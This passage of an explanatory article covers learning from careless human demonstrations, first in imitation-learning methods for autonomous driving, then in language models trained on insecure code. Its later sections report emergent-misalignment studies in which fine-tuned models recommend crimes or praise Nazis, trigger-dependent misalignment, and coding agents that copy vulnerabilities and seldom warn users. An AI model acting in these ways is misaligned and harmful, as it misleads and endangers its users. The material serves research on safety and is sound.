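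The tests of CoCoRL used a simulated four-way junction, with artificial drivers optimised to respect the same limits. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the agent had to go straight on. In another, the agent learned among very defensive drivers and then had to drive among very aggressive ones. CoCoRL stayed safe in both and performed well with about 200 demonstrations. When the search found no acceptable policy, the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and safe distances when they conflicted with the reward. Even a perfect copy of the demonstrators became unsafe when the other drivers changed.

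The guarantee depends on every demonstrator being safe, which the researchers name as a main limitation. One careless driver can do more damage here than in behaviour cloning. Suppose 199 drivers keep a headway of 2 seconds and one keeps 0.8. The average is 1.994 seconds, so a policy trained with squared error hardly changes. CoCoRL, however, now treats 0.8 seconds as safe. If the agent's task rewards short headways, even indirectly through faster progress, the agent has a reason to shorten its headway to 0.8 seconds. When the rewards are also weighted sums of the same numbers, no allowed policy scores higher than the best demonstrator's, and here that demonstrator could be the careless driver.

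### Learning from marked mistakes

If some teachers are careless, people can mark examples of what the agent should avoid. *OSIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2026) assumes that the agent has a large set of recordings that achieve the task with varying degrees of safety, and a small set that someone has marked as undesirable, such as recordings of drivers running red lights.

OSIL first trains a network to estimate the cost of each action. It adds up the costs over a stretch of driving and uses the same formula that turns people's choices between clips into a reward, except that here the marked recording should come out as more costly than an unmarked one. Some unmarked recordings are also dangerous, but the comparison works as long as the marked ones are worse on average. A second network estimates the future cost $Q$ of an action, and the policy then trains to minimise

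$$-\log \pi(a\mid s)+\lambda\,Q\big(s,\pi(s)\big)$$

averaged over the recordings. The first term rewards imitation, and the second penalises actions that seem likely to lead to the marked behaviour. The weight $\lambda$ rises when the policy's choices look more costly than those in the recordings.

The researchers tested OSIL on six simulated tasks with 50 marked recordings each. In three, a simulated walker or swimmer had to move fast without breaking a speed limit, and in the others a small robot had to avoid hazards. Averaged over the tasks, OSIL did nearly 2.8 times better on safety than the best competing method, without losing performance. On a task with 673 recordings, its results worsened as the number of marked ones fell from 50 to 5, but it still beat the competing methods. It also beat them when 20% of the marks were wrong.

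These marks were better than a person could easily supply. Burnwal and colleagues chose the 50 recordings at random from successful runs in the most costly 30%, using costs calculated by the simulator. For real driving, somebody would have to recognise the bad recordings without that score. The researchers acknowledge that the marks can carry human biases and that the agent may not learn to avoid behaviour that the marked recordings don't show.

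The cost network can miss a common lapse even if it appears in the marked recordings. Suppose annotators mark only red-light violations, and drivers tailgate in 30% of the marked recordings and 30% of the others. Because tailgating is equally common in both sets, the cost network doesn't learn to penalise it, and the policy keeps copying it. To prevent this, the annotators would have to mark tailgating too, which they are unlikely to do if they consider it normal.

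Unequal treatment is even harder to mark, because it can be seen only across many drives. Annotators could mark every failure to stop for a waiting pedestrian, but this would work only if they noticed the failures equally often for both groups of pedestrians.

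## Training an agent to be safer than its teacher

An agent can become safer than the people it learns from, but demonstrations alone cannot define what "safer" means. Somebody has to specify the safety goal, or label some examples as good and others as bad. Engineers can then keep most of the human driving and remove the worst, or replace it all with trial and error in a simulator.

### Choosing which demonstrations to copy

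The simplest method is to discard bad demonstrations or give them less weight in training. How well this works depends on how engineers judge quality. Tesla's staff graded clips by eye, but a benchmark score would take less work. Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough*, looked for poor human driving in the NAVSIM benchmark. They found a driver in Singapore on the wrong side of the road and one in Las Vegas who turned left against a traffic light.

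In the test scenes where the human driver scored below 85 out of 100 on NAVSIM's original measure, the drivers got full marks for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and 99.6 for time to collision, but only 60.1 for progress. Slow progress accounts for 16.6 of the 17.7 points they lost. Engineers who used this score to clean their data would mostly discard slow driving, some of which may have been careful driving. The benchmark's second version seems more useful for this purpose, because in scenes where the human drivers scored below 80 on it, they averaged 70.4 for obeying traffic lights and 46.2 for keeping to their lane.

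Discarding careless drivers can also remove most of the emergencies. In the earlier example of 1,000 hours, the careless half of the drivers had eighteen of the twenty emergencies. If engineers delete those drivers' data, two emergencies remain in 500 hours, and the share of emergency frames falls from one in 60,000 to one in 300,000. The agent learns to keep a better headway but has even fewer examples of how to drive in an emergency.

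Weighting careless demonstrations less than careful ones is a compromise. Suppose they count a quarter as much. If careless drivers keep a headway of 0.8 seconds and careful drivers keep 2 seconds, a policy trained with squared error learns a headway of 1.76 seconds, compared with 1.4 when both groups count equally. Emergencies keep about half of their original share of the training objective. But careless drivers still supply 69% of the emergency examples by weight, down from 90%, so the agent learns from many late reactions.

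### Imitating within a safe set

A policy trained only on safe actions can still be unsafe, because the learner adds its own errors. Cao and Borrelli (2026), in *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning*, show this with a simulated racing car. Their teacher is a program that plans ahead using a model of the car. It is fast but careless: in 31 of 120 runs, the car strayed too far from the centre of the track or turned more than 90 degrees from the track's direction.

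The researchers gave this teacher a safety filter, which looks for the safe action closest to the one proposed. An action counts as safe if the car could still steer to the centre and brake afterwards without leaving the track. With the filter on, the teacher never broke the limits, but a policy that copied the filtered teacher still broke them in 6.7% of runs.

Cao and Borrelli's own method uses the filter during training and removes it afterwards. Each round of training starts with an imitation step, which moves the policy's actions towards the teacher's. Up to eight safety steps follow. In each one, the filter corrects the policy's current actions in a sample of states, and the network trains towards the corrected actions.

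The usual alternative is to add a penalty for unsafe actions to the imitation loss. Take the earlier example of a teacher who holds a steady speed close behind a lorry, and suppose that only an acceleration of −1 or lower is safe. If the loss is the squared distance from the teacher's action plus $\lambda$ times the squared distance from the nearest safe one, the best acceleration is

$$a=-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

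which is −0.91 when $\lambda$ is 10 and never quite reaches −1. Now suppose that an imitation step covers a tenth of the way to the teacher's action, and each safety step covers half of the remaining distance to the safe one. A policy that starts at −1 is at −0.997 after one imitation step and five safety steps, and more safety steps would bring it closer still.

In the racing task, all the learned policies drove without the filter.

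| Driver | Runs that broke the limits | Average lap |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Teacher with the filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Imitation of the teacher | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered teacher | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with a penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Alternating imitation and safety steps | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

The alternating method was about as fast as plain imitation and broke the limits far less often. The penalty method was sensitive to the weight given to the penalty. When the researchers raised that weight from 0.1 to 10, the method's laps became slower and it broke the limits in 20.7% of runs.

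The arithmetic above explains only part of this success. The filter changed the policy's action in only 6% to 7.5% of the sampled states. Because all states share one network, 88% to 95% of the change from the safety steps fell on states that needed no correction. Cao and Borrelli conclude that the method worked through the data it collected with DAgger, because a policy with safety steps reached states where the teacher's answers were safer to copy.

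To test this, they trained new policies by plain imitation on data from earlier runs. Policies trained on data from a run that had used safety steps broke the limits in 3.6% of runs, compared with 30.6% for those trained on data from a plain imitation run. The 30.6% is twice the rate of the original imitation policies, so retraining made the results noisier, but the gap is large enough to support the explanation.

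*Fail-Safe Adversarial Generative Imitation Learning* (Geiger and Straehle, 2022) keeps the safety check in place while the agent drives. The network proposes how hard to accelerate or brake and how hard to move sideways. A final layer divides the possible actions into small boxes. It treats a box as safe only if the car could still avoid a crash with an emergency manoeuvre, whatever the other drivers do within assumed limits. If the proposed action falls in an unsafe box, the layer moves it to the nearest safe one. If there is no safe box, the car carries out a stored emergency manoeuvre. A car that starts in a safe state therefore stays safe as long as the assumptions hold.

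They tested the method on highD, the German motorway recordings. Their agent never crashed or left the road, while an agent trained by adversarial imitation without the layer did so in 11% to 13% of runs. However, their agent's paths were 26% to 32% further from the human drivers' paths than the other agent's were. The test ignored vehicles once they were behind the agent and excluded scenes that were unsafe from the start, so the result does not cover rear-end collisions caused by following cars or recovery from a dangerous position.

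The layer was also active during training. If engineers add it only afterwards, it can push the car into situations that the network never learned to handle. In the paper's example, the layer steers a car onto the hard shoulder, and the car stays there because it has no data on how to return. Geiger and Straehle prove that the extra imitation error can then grow with the square of the drive's length, whereas it grows only in proportion to the length when the layer is present in training. The motorway test showed little of this difference. Adding the layer afterwards also prevented every crash, and the paths were at most 4% further from the human ones. But the researchers compared paths over only four seconds, which leaves little time for errors to build up.

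The headway such a layer requires depends on its designers' assumptions. Suppose both cars are travelling at 72 km/h, the car ahead can brake at 8 metres per second squared, and the agent can brake at 6 after a delay of 0.2 seconds. The agent then needs a gap of 12.3 metres, or a headway of 0.62 seconds, so the layer would allow a headway of 0.8 seconds copied from a careless driver. That may be fine for a machine that reacts quickly. With a delay of one second, the required headway would be 1.42 seconds. More pessimistic assumptions make the car safer if they are right, but Geiger and Straehle acknowledge that planning for the worst case can make it too cautious.

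### Beating the demonstrations on every measure

A safe set gives an agent no reason to be safer than the set requires. Another approach is to list several costs and train the agent to beat each demonstration on all of them. The training objective is to minimise subdominance, which measures how far the agent falls short of this. Against one demonstration, it is

$$\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \alpha_k\,(f_k-\tilde f_k)+1\big)$$

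where $f_k$ is the agent's cost on measure $k$, $\tilde f_k$ is the teacher's, and $1/\alpha_k$ is the margin by which the agent has to do better.

Suppose drivers are judged on the minutes a trip takes and the seconds they spend tailgating, with margins of 1 minute and 10 seconds. A careless driver takes 30 minutes and tailgates for 60 seconds, while a careful one takes 34 minutes and tailgates for 10 seconds. An agent that takes 31 minutes and tailgates for 20 seconds has a subdominance of 2 against the careless driver, entirely because it is slower, and 2 against the careful driver, entirely because it tailgates more. An agent that took 29 minutes and never tailgated would have a subdominance of 0 against both.

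Once the agent clearly tailgates less than the careless driver, that driver's tailgating no longer affects training. Engineers therefore don't have to identify the careless drivers first. They also don't have to decide how to weigh tailgating against trip time, because an agent that does better on both is better whatever the weighting. But if no policy can beat both drivers, the agent has to compromise, and the careless driver's short trip still pushes it to drive faster.

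Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, trained agents this way. They drew on satisficing theory, the idea that people facing a hard task often settle for good-enough behaviour. They used reinforcement learning to reduce subdominance in five simulated tasks, including balancing a pole and landing a spacecraft. For each task, a mediocre program supplied 100 demonstrations. The main version of the method beat the average demonstration in all five tasks, while behaviour cloning did so in two.

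A competing method, which inferred a single score from ranked demonstrations, kept the pole almost perfectly upright but moved the cart sideways much more than the demonstrators had. Subdominance guards against this kind of side effect, provided someone has listed sideways movement as something to minimise.

The result with human teachers was less convincing. People landing the simulated spacecraft scored an average of 173 points, the main version of the method scored 193, and behaviour cloning scored −75. Four other versions of the method scored between −487 and 6. Two of these looked for the best parts of each demonstration. Shah and colleagues had hoped this would let an agent learn from a good stretch of a poor attempt, which is a sensible idea, but this experiment doesn't support it. In driving, such an agent could copy someone's careful approach to a school but not the tailgating on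 the way there.

In another test, the researchers sorted the program's demonstrations by their true scores and removed the best or worst 10% to 40%. As the remaining demonstrations got worse, their method generally held up better than the alternatives, although the competing method did exceptionally well with a running robot. They could sort the demonstrations because the simulator supplied true scores, which recordings of real driving lack.

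*Superhuman Fairness* (Memarrast, Vu and Ziebart, 2023) applies subdominance to decisions about people. Its four costs are prediction error and the gaps between groups in demographic parity, equalised odds and predictive rate parity. Predictive rate parity holds when, among people who received the same decision, equal shares of each group turned out to qualify.

The researchers used 45,222 census records, grouped by sex, and 6,172 records from a dataset on reoffending, grouped by race. For each dataset, existing fairness programs produced 50 sets of decisions for the new system to beat. In some tests the researchers first changed 20% of the outcomes and group labels at random, to imitate human error. Their system beat 96% to 100% of the sets on all four measures at once. The best simple alternative beat 16% to 100% of them, depending on the test.

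A system can be fairer than its teacher and still be unfair. In the census test with random errors, the system's gap in demographic parity was only 3.1 percentage points, but its gap in predictive rate parity was 17.6 points. Likewise, a policy that cut the Portland drivers' 10-point racial gap in stopping to 9 points would be fairer than the drivers but would still discriminate.

Random errors are also easier to correct than a bias that all the teachers share. Memarrast and colleagues assume that the teachers mean well but make mistakes, and they acknowledge that their method may not be fair enough if this assumption is wrong. The method also does not account for any kind of fairness left out of the costs.

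### Adding reinforcement learning

Engineers often train a driving network by imitation and then improve it with reinforcement learning, or combine the two in one objective, as Waymo did. Lian and colleagues argue that imitation and reward can conflict when they train a single network. Their system, PaIR-Drive, has a separate branch for each.

The imitation branch learns to copy the human driver's path. In training, the reinforcement branch also starts from that path, but it tries variations such as moving left, moving right, speeding up or slowing down. The variations branch out further at later points along the path, forming a tree. The NAVSIM simulator scores the resulting paths, and each path's advantage is

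$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is its reward, and $\bar r$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If four paths earn 0.5, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.9, their advantages are −1.67, 0.33, 0.33 and 1. Training makes the last path more likely and the first one less likely. When the system drives, the reinforcement branch starts from the path that the imitation branch proposes, and another network predicts which variation would score best.

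PaIR-Drive scored 91.2 on NAVSIM's original measure, below the human drivers' 94.7. When Lian and colleagues let the reinforcement branch adjust the recorded human paths directly, the human score rose to 95.5 on that measure and from 90.3 to 91.9 on the benchmark's second version. In the scenes where people had scored below 80 on the second version, the score rose from 50.0 to 60.8. Part of this larger gain is to be expected, because scenes chosen for low scores have more room for improvement.

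The adjustments corrected only some of the human lapses. In these difficult scenes, the score for obeying traffic lights rose from 70.4 to 77.5 and the score for lane keeping rose from 46.2 to 66.5, but one of the comfort scores fell. The test also gave the system the path that a person had driven, which a car on the road would not have.

### Driving without human trajectories

*DriveZero*, the technical report from Xiaomi, goes further and removes human paths from the training targets. Its agent, DriveRL, starts with random behaviour and learns by trial and error from the reward described earlier. The simulator builds scenes from 922,703 nuPlan recordings and runs 196,608 scenes at once on 96 graphics processors. Training took about 21 hours, during which the agent could gather up to 2.9 million hours of simulated driving.

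The recordings still influence what DriveRL learns. They supply the starting scenes, much of the traffic, and the agent's goals, which are taken from places the human driver later reached. If that driver ran a red light, the goal may lie beyond the light, and DriveRL's main reward doesn't penalise crossing on red. But the agent chooses its own path and speed.

The simulator can also add emergencies that the recordings lack. When a scene starts, each vehicle just ahead of the agent has a 3% chance of becoming a candidate for sudden braking. At each of the 110 steps, a candidate has a 5% chance of braking to a stop at up to 10 metres per second squared. Almost every candidate brakes at some point, so about 3% of these vehicles stop suddenly within 22 seconds. The German motorway recordings contained almost no braking anywhere near that hard.

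This could teach the agent to keep its distance even though its reward has no term for headway. At 72 km/h, a car braking at 10 metres per second squared stops in 20 metres. DriveRL can increase its braking by at most 8 metres per second squared each second. If it never brakes harder than 8 metres per second squared, it needs almost 35 metres to stop, even if it reacts at once. To avoid a crash, it needs a headway of at least 0.73 seconds, or 0.93 seconds if it reacts one step later. With that delay, a headway of 0.8 seconds would lead to crashes in training.

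DriveRL receives the exact positions of other road users, which a car with cameras doesn't have. The team therefore trained a second network, DriveZero, to imitate DriveRL's paths using camera images. DriveZero still learns by imitation, but its teacher is a program that can demonstrate several actions in the same scene. For example, the team could make DriveRL turn left where the human driver had gone straight on, and add that path to the training data.

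DriveZero proposes 64 paths at a time. A separate part of the network, which learned from the NAVSIM benchmark's own scoring rules, predicts how each path would score on collisions, time to collision, progress and the other parts of the benchmark. The car takes the path with the highest predicted total.

### What the benchmark results establish

On the three sets of nuPlan scenarios with replayed traffic, DriveRL beat the recorded human drivers by 1.6, 4.0 and 0.5 points out of 100. Its lead was 14 to 20 points when the traffic reacted, but that comparison is unfair to the recorded drivers. When DriveRL could simulate up to 64 alternative actions for one second each before choosing one, its average score rose from 93.0 to 93.6.

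On NAVSIM, DriveZero matched the human score of 94.8. It reached 95.3 after the team added 237,000 simulated scenes to the original 100,000. Its advantage over human drivers is in how much progress it makes along the route, not in safety.

The team also trained a smaller version of DriveZero with different teachers, keeping everything else the same. The first row of the table gives the human drivers' own scores.

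| Driver | Avoiding collisions | Time to collision | Progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 100 | 100 | 87.5 | 94.8 |
| DriveZero, imitating human paths | 98.8 | 95.3 | 92.0 | 93.9 |
| DriveZero, imitating DriveRL | 98.6 | 95.3 | 91.6 | 93.6 |
| DriveZero, imitating DriveRL with extra destinations | 99.2 | 96.3 | 91.8 | 94.4 |

Replacing the human paths with DriveRL's made the total slightly worse. The total improved only when DriveRL also demonstrated routes to other destinations, and most of the improvement was in safety. This supports the argument for a teacher that can demonstrate more situations, but it doesn't show that DriveRL's driving is better to copy than human driving in the same situation.

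The version that imitated human paths also scored 92.0 for progress, well above the human drivers' 87.5. The most likely explanation is that part of the network chooses the path with the highest predicted score. DriveZero's progress advantage over human drivers may therefore come more from training on the benchmark's scoring rules than from removing human demonstrations.

DriveRL's reward also overlaps with the benchmarks. It covers collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort, which both nuPlan and NAVSIM score, and speeding, which nuPlan scores. The results are good evidence that an agent can drive better than people by these criteria without copying human driving. They are much weaker evidence about goals missing from both the reward and the benchmark, such as stopping at red lights in the case of nuPlan. Time to collision does not detect steady tailgating, so we also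 can't tell from the scores whether the sudden braking in training taught DriveRL to keep a safe headway. Neither benchmark measures whether the car yields equally to different groups of pedestrians.

HUGSIM, a simulator DriveZero was not trained in, provides a more independent test. It rebuilds scenes from four other sets of recordings and lets the car's actions change what happens next. DriveZero scored 46.6 out of 100, compared with 38.5 for the best earlier system, so its abilities carry over to some extent. But it completed only 54.5% of the route on average, and the test has no human score for comparison.

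Xiaomi has also put DriveRL on a small fleet of vehicles and demonstrated it on a crowded city street. The cars used a version trained on the company's own recordings, and detection and mapping systems supplied the positions of other road users, so the demonstration did not test the camera-only DriveZero. The report does not give the distance driven, the number of human interventions or the collision rate. The demonstration is evidence that an agent trained without human paths can handle dense traffic, but it doesn't show that the agent is safer than a person. In America, a vehicle is in a police-reported crash once every 484,000 km on average. A fleet would need to cover about 1.45 million km without such a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes less often than the average driver.

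## Language models trained on careless human code and text

Xiaomi's engineers could do without human driving because they had a simulator and a reward. Language models still start from human writing, including the code that programmers have put online. In the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text one short piece at a time by minimising

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

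where $x_t$ is the piece that the writer put at position $t$. This is behaviour cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next piece as the teacher's action. The formula has no term for whether a statement is true or a program is secure. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller dataset, often one of good answers for it to copy.

Code that works but is insecure is like an uneventful drive spent too close to the car ahead. Suppose a program removes people from a mailing list by pasting whatever address they type into a database command. It works for every ordinary address, but someone who types part of a command instead may be able to delete the whole list, an attack called SQL injection. The programmer completed the stated task but missed the unstated goal of keeping the list secure, and the mistake does no harm until someone exploits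 it.

### What early code models copied

GitHub's Copilot, released in 2021, suggests code as a programmer types. It originally ran on a descendant of Codex, a model that OpenAI had trained on public code. Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs that a naive programmer might complete insecurely. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs were vulnerable. The researchers chose the tasks because they were risky, so the figure does not apply to ordinary code. They also didn't give the same tasks to human programmers, so we can't tell whether Copilot introduced vulnerabilities more often than the people whose code it was trained on.

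One of the tasks was a mailing list like the one above. Of Copilot's 25 suggestions, 6 were vulnerable. When the researchers added another database function that was open to SQL injection, 17 of 18 suggestions were vulnerable. When the added function was safe, none of the 18 were. Adding a comment that asked for the code to work "in a secure manner" did not help, and 10 of 25 suggestions were vulnerable.

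Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, found similar copying of ordinary bugs. They gave Codex 158 small programming problems, each after three solved examples. Codex wrote worse code when the examples contained subtle bugs than when they were correct, and the gap was wider for larger models. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code contained bugs helped only a little.

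An accurate imitator should behave this way. Suppose half of the training code comes from careful programmers, who leave bugs in 10% of their functions, and half from careless ones, who leave bugs in 40%. After three functions with bugs, the odds are 64 to 1 that the programmer is careless, so the next function has a bug about 40% of the time. After three correct functions, the next one has a bug about 17% of the time. A small model that can't tell the two kinds of programmer apart would produce bugs 25% of the time in both cases. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) explains the Codex result similarly, and notes that the larger models still wrote more correct code overall.

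Bugs in partial code can also stop a model from completing it correctly. In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), four models completed 41% to 55% of programs correctly from clean partial code, but only 0.5% to 3% when that code contained a potential bug. The paper suggests that the models either overlooked the bug or failed to work around it. Chen and colleagues think confusion explains little of their own result, because bugs like the ones they used are common in the training data.

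### Current models

Models have since become much better at writing code that works, but security has improved far less. In *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, Lagonsin (2026) reports on a test of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 200 tasks. They solved 83% to 95% of the tasks, compared with 44% to 61% for an earlier generation. Only 24% to 36% of their answers both worked and avoided the security flaw in question. Checkmarx, a company that sells security software, funded the study.

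Veracode, which sells security tools, has tested more than 100 models over four years. Its *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) gives an average pass rate of 56% on its security tasks, unchanged over that period. The best model it tested in summer 2026 passed 68% of the tasks. *AI-generated code is still frequently failing security checks* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Claude and GPT-6 models led the rankings by October, but that failures were still frequent.

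Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*. They took 150 real vulnerabilities, removed the code around each one and asked six models to write it again. They made three tasks from each vulnerability, ranging from filling in a function to rebuilding a large part of the project. The instructions described what the code should do and never mentioned security. The best model, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was secure and worked in 25.1% of the 450 tasks. The researchers then repeated the test on four of the models with one added sentence asking for secure code.

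| Model | Works | Works and is secure | Works, with reminder | Works and is secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 89.1% | 24.7% | 87.6% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 22.0% | 91.8% | 37.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 21.3% | 87.6% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 18.0% | 70.4% | 19.1% |

These rates are low partly because every task comes from a place where real code had a vulnerability. But the reminder shows that three of the models could write secure code much more often than they did. For GPT-5.6-Sol, it raised the share of working programs that were secure from 28% to 53%.

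In one task, Kimi-K3 had to rebuild a feature that imports files. It wrote 33 checks of its own, and found and fixed a problem with corrupt archives. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the feature worked, but it failed all four security tests because an uploaded file could control what kinds of object the program created.

Security experts examined 20 failed attempts by each model and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Kimi-K3 instead tended to leave out anything the instructions did not mention, and many of Qwen3.8-Max's failures were programs that froze or ran too slowly.

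The models did best on memory safety, such as checking that a program doesn't write past the end of a list, with 34.3% of attempts both working and secure. For flaws that expose private information, only 0.7% were. A programmer can see from the code that a memory check is needed, but protecting private information requires knowing who should see which data, and the instructions didn't include that.

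Nearby code still influences current models, as it did Copilot. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents, language models that can explore and edit a whole project, to fill 20 gaps in real C and C++ projects. Each gap came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Across five models, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower when the similar code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%. Warning the agents not to bring in bugs from existing code reduced the difference but did not eliminate it, and telling them to follow the project's style increased it.

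When the researchers asked three of the models to review their own vulnerable code, the models identified the copied flaw in 69.9% of cases. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation why the models had written the code that way, in 76.5% of cases the models cited similar code elsewhere in the project. A model's account of its own reasons can be wrong, but the comparison between the two versions supports this explanation. Without being asked, no model warned the user about the flaw in more than 11.8% of cases.

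Here the agent picks up carelessness from the project's code rather than from its training data. Users often want new code to match a project's conventions, but the effect could build up over time because, as Sun and colleagues point out, one agent's insecure code can become the example that the next agent follows.

### Harmful answers from insecure code

In all these cases, the model repeats the kind of mistake found in its training data. Betley and colleagues found in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training on insecure code can also change a model's behaviour much more broadly. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained vulnerabilities. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it.

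The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, such as those recommending crimes or praising Nazis. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect varied between models and was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models.

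In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The misaligned answers largely disappeared, even though the code was the same. Fine-tuning on secure code did not produce them either. The harmful answers therefore depended on the vulnerable code being provided without a good reason.

A simple calculation shows how giving a reason for the request could matter so much. Suppose a learner starts by assigning a 1% probability that the assistant in the examples is malicious. Suppose also that a malicious assistant writes insecure code for an unsuspecting user 90% of the time, and a well-meaning one does so by mistake 10% of the time. Each insecure answer then multiplies the odds of malice by nine, so after three answers the probability rises to 88%. If the user asks for insecure code for a class, both kinds of assistant supply it equally often, and the probability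 stays at 1%. Fine-tuning could have a similar effect if the model already contains something like a malicious character, though it does not literally perform this calculation.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning can make a model misaligned by strengthening features it already had. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) broke GPT-4o's internal activity down into 2.1 million features and looked for those that had become more active after fine-tuning. One of them, which they call a "toxic persona", most strongly affected the misaligned answers. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced such answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models suppressed them. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), blocking a small set of such features throughout fine-tuning cut the misalignment rate from 27.7%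 to zero.

Wang and colleagues got the same effect by training models on incorrect advice about health, law and car maintenance, and by rewarding incorrect answers in reinforcement learning. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) lists replications in several families of models. It also finds that different kinds of training data produce noticeably different characters, so a single "evil" persona is probably too simple an explanation.

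It is much less clear that ordinary human carelessness has this effect. Every answer in Betley and colleagues' dataset contained vulnerable code, while real code comes from both careful and careless programmers. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on data written by people, broad misalignment appeared only if the model had become slightly incoherent or was already slightly misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) collected web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on them did, perhaps because a model needs to see an assistant behaving badly before it does so itself.

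Mixing in good data also seems to help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary conversation, and only one of six models became significantly misaligned. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples were enough to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code.

But adding good training data may only hide the problem. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was told to write its answers as Python text, which resembled the insecure examples. Fine-tuning on 10,000 good examples after the insecure code did not fully remove this effect. In another test, GPT-4o was trained on recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish.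 It answered normally when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Dubiński and colleagues later found misalignment in the classroom control too. After fine-tuning on the classroom examples, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers when the prompt said that the task was for educational purposes.

### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

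Inoculation prompting uses the idea behind the classroom control to prevent misalignment. Developers prompt the model to show the unwanted behaviour during fine-tuning, then leave the prompt out when people use the model. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on insecure code while telling it in the prompt that it was "a malicious, evil assistant". When they removed the prompt after training, the model did not give the misaligned answers that training on insecure code usually causes.

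In a toy experiment, Wichers and colleagues (2025, *Inoculation Prompting*) trained a model on answers that were both playful and brief, but wanted it to learn only the playfulness. They asked for brief answers during training but not afterwards. The model became almost as playful as it did with ordinary training and picked up almost none of the brevity.

The training formula may explain why this works. Suppose a model would write a given piece of insecure code with a probability of 1% after a normal request and 60% after a request for insecure code. The loss on that example is $-\ln 0.01=4.6$ in the first case and $-\ln 0.6=0.5$ in the second. In the second case, the prompt already accounts for most of the behaviour, so training should change the model less. If this is right, prompts that bring out the behaviour more strongly should protect better. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) reports that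 Wichers and colleagues found that they tend to.

These results support the view that a model learns something beyond the act itself when a lapse is unexplained. The same insecure code leads to different behaviour depending on whether the prompt gives a reason for it. But the model still learns the act. Tan and colleagues could easily bring the misaligned answers back by telling the model that it was evil, and some also returned with prompts about writing insecure code, or even secure code.

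Dubiński and colleagues likewise found that harmless prompts could trigger the behaviour if they resembled the inoculation prompt. The effect was weaker when the model learned from its own answers or from examples with written reasoning. Both conditions probably hold in reinforcement learning, where Anthropic has used inoculation prompting for its own models. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) describes a newer version of the technique that makes the behaviour less likely to appear by accident, but users can still get it by asking.

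Chen and colleagues suggested labelling training code by quality and then asking the model for high-quality code. Engineers could try something similar with driving, although somebody would first have to identify the careless drivers. The driving policy could have an extra input that marks the driver in each demonstration as careful or careless. It could then learn a headway of 2 seconds from the careful drivers and 0.8 seconds from the careless ones, and engineers would set the input to "careful" on the road.

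### Where the comparison with driving fails

Language models learn from security manuals and bug reports as well as from insecure code. A one-sentence instruction can therefore make their code much safer, and they can often find their own mistakes when asked. A policy trained only on recorded driving has learned from no written advice, so telling it to drive carefully would have no effect.

Such a policy also hasn't learned about malicious characters from books and websites. If the persona explanation is right, there is little reason to expect copying a short headway to make a car hostile in other ways. It might still learn to speed or run red lights, but only if its teachers did those things.

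After learning to imitate, language models go through further training, including on human feedback and with reinforcement learning, which makes it harder to trace a lapse back to human writing. Developers could use these stages to reward secure code, but a reward for passing tests of whether code works leaves out security, just as a driving reward can leave out red lights. Wu and colleagues suspect that models neglect security partly because of the current focus on passing tests.

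Software also faces attackers, who can look for a vulnerability and use it repeatedly, whereas a driver who follows too closely is in danger only when the car ahead brakes hard. However, developers can review code and test it for known flaws before anyone uses it.
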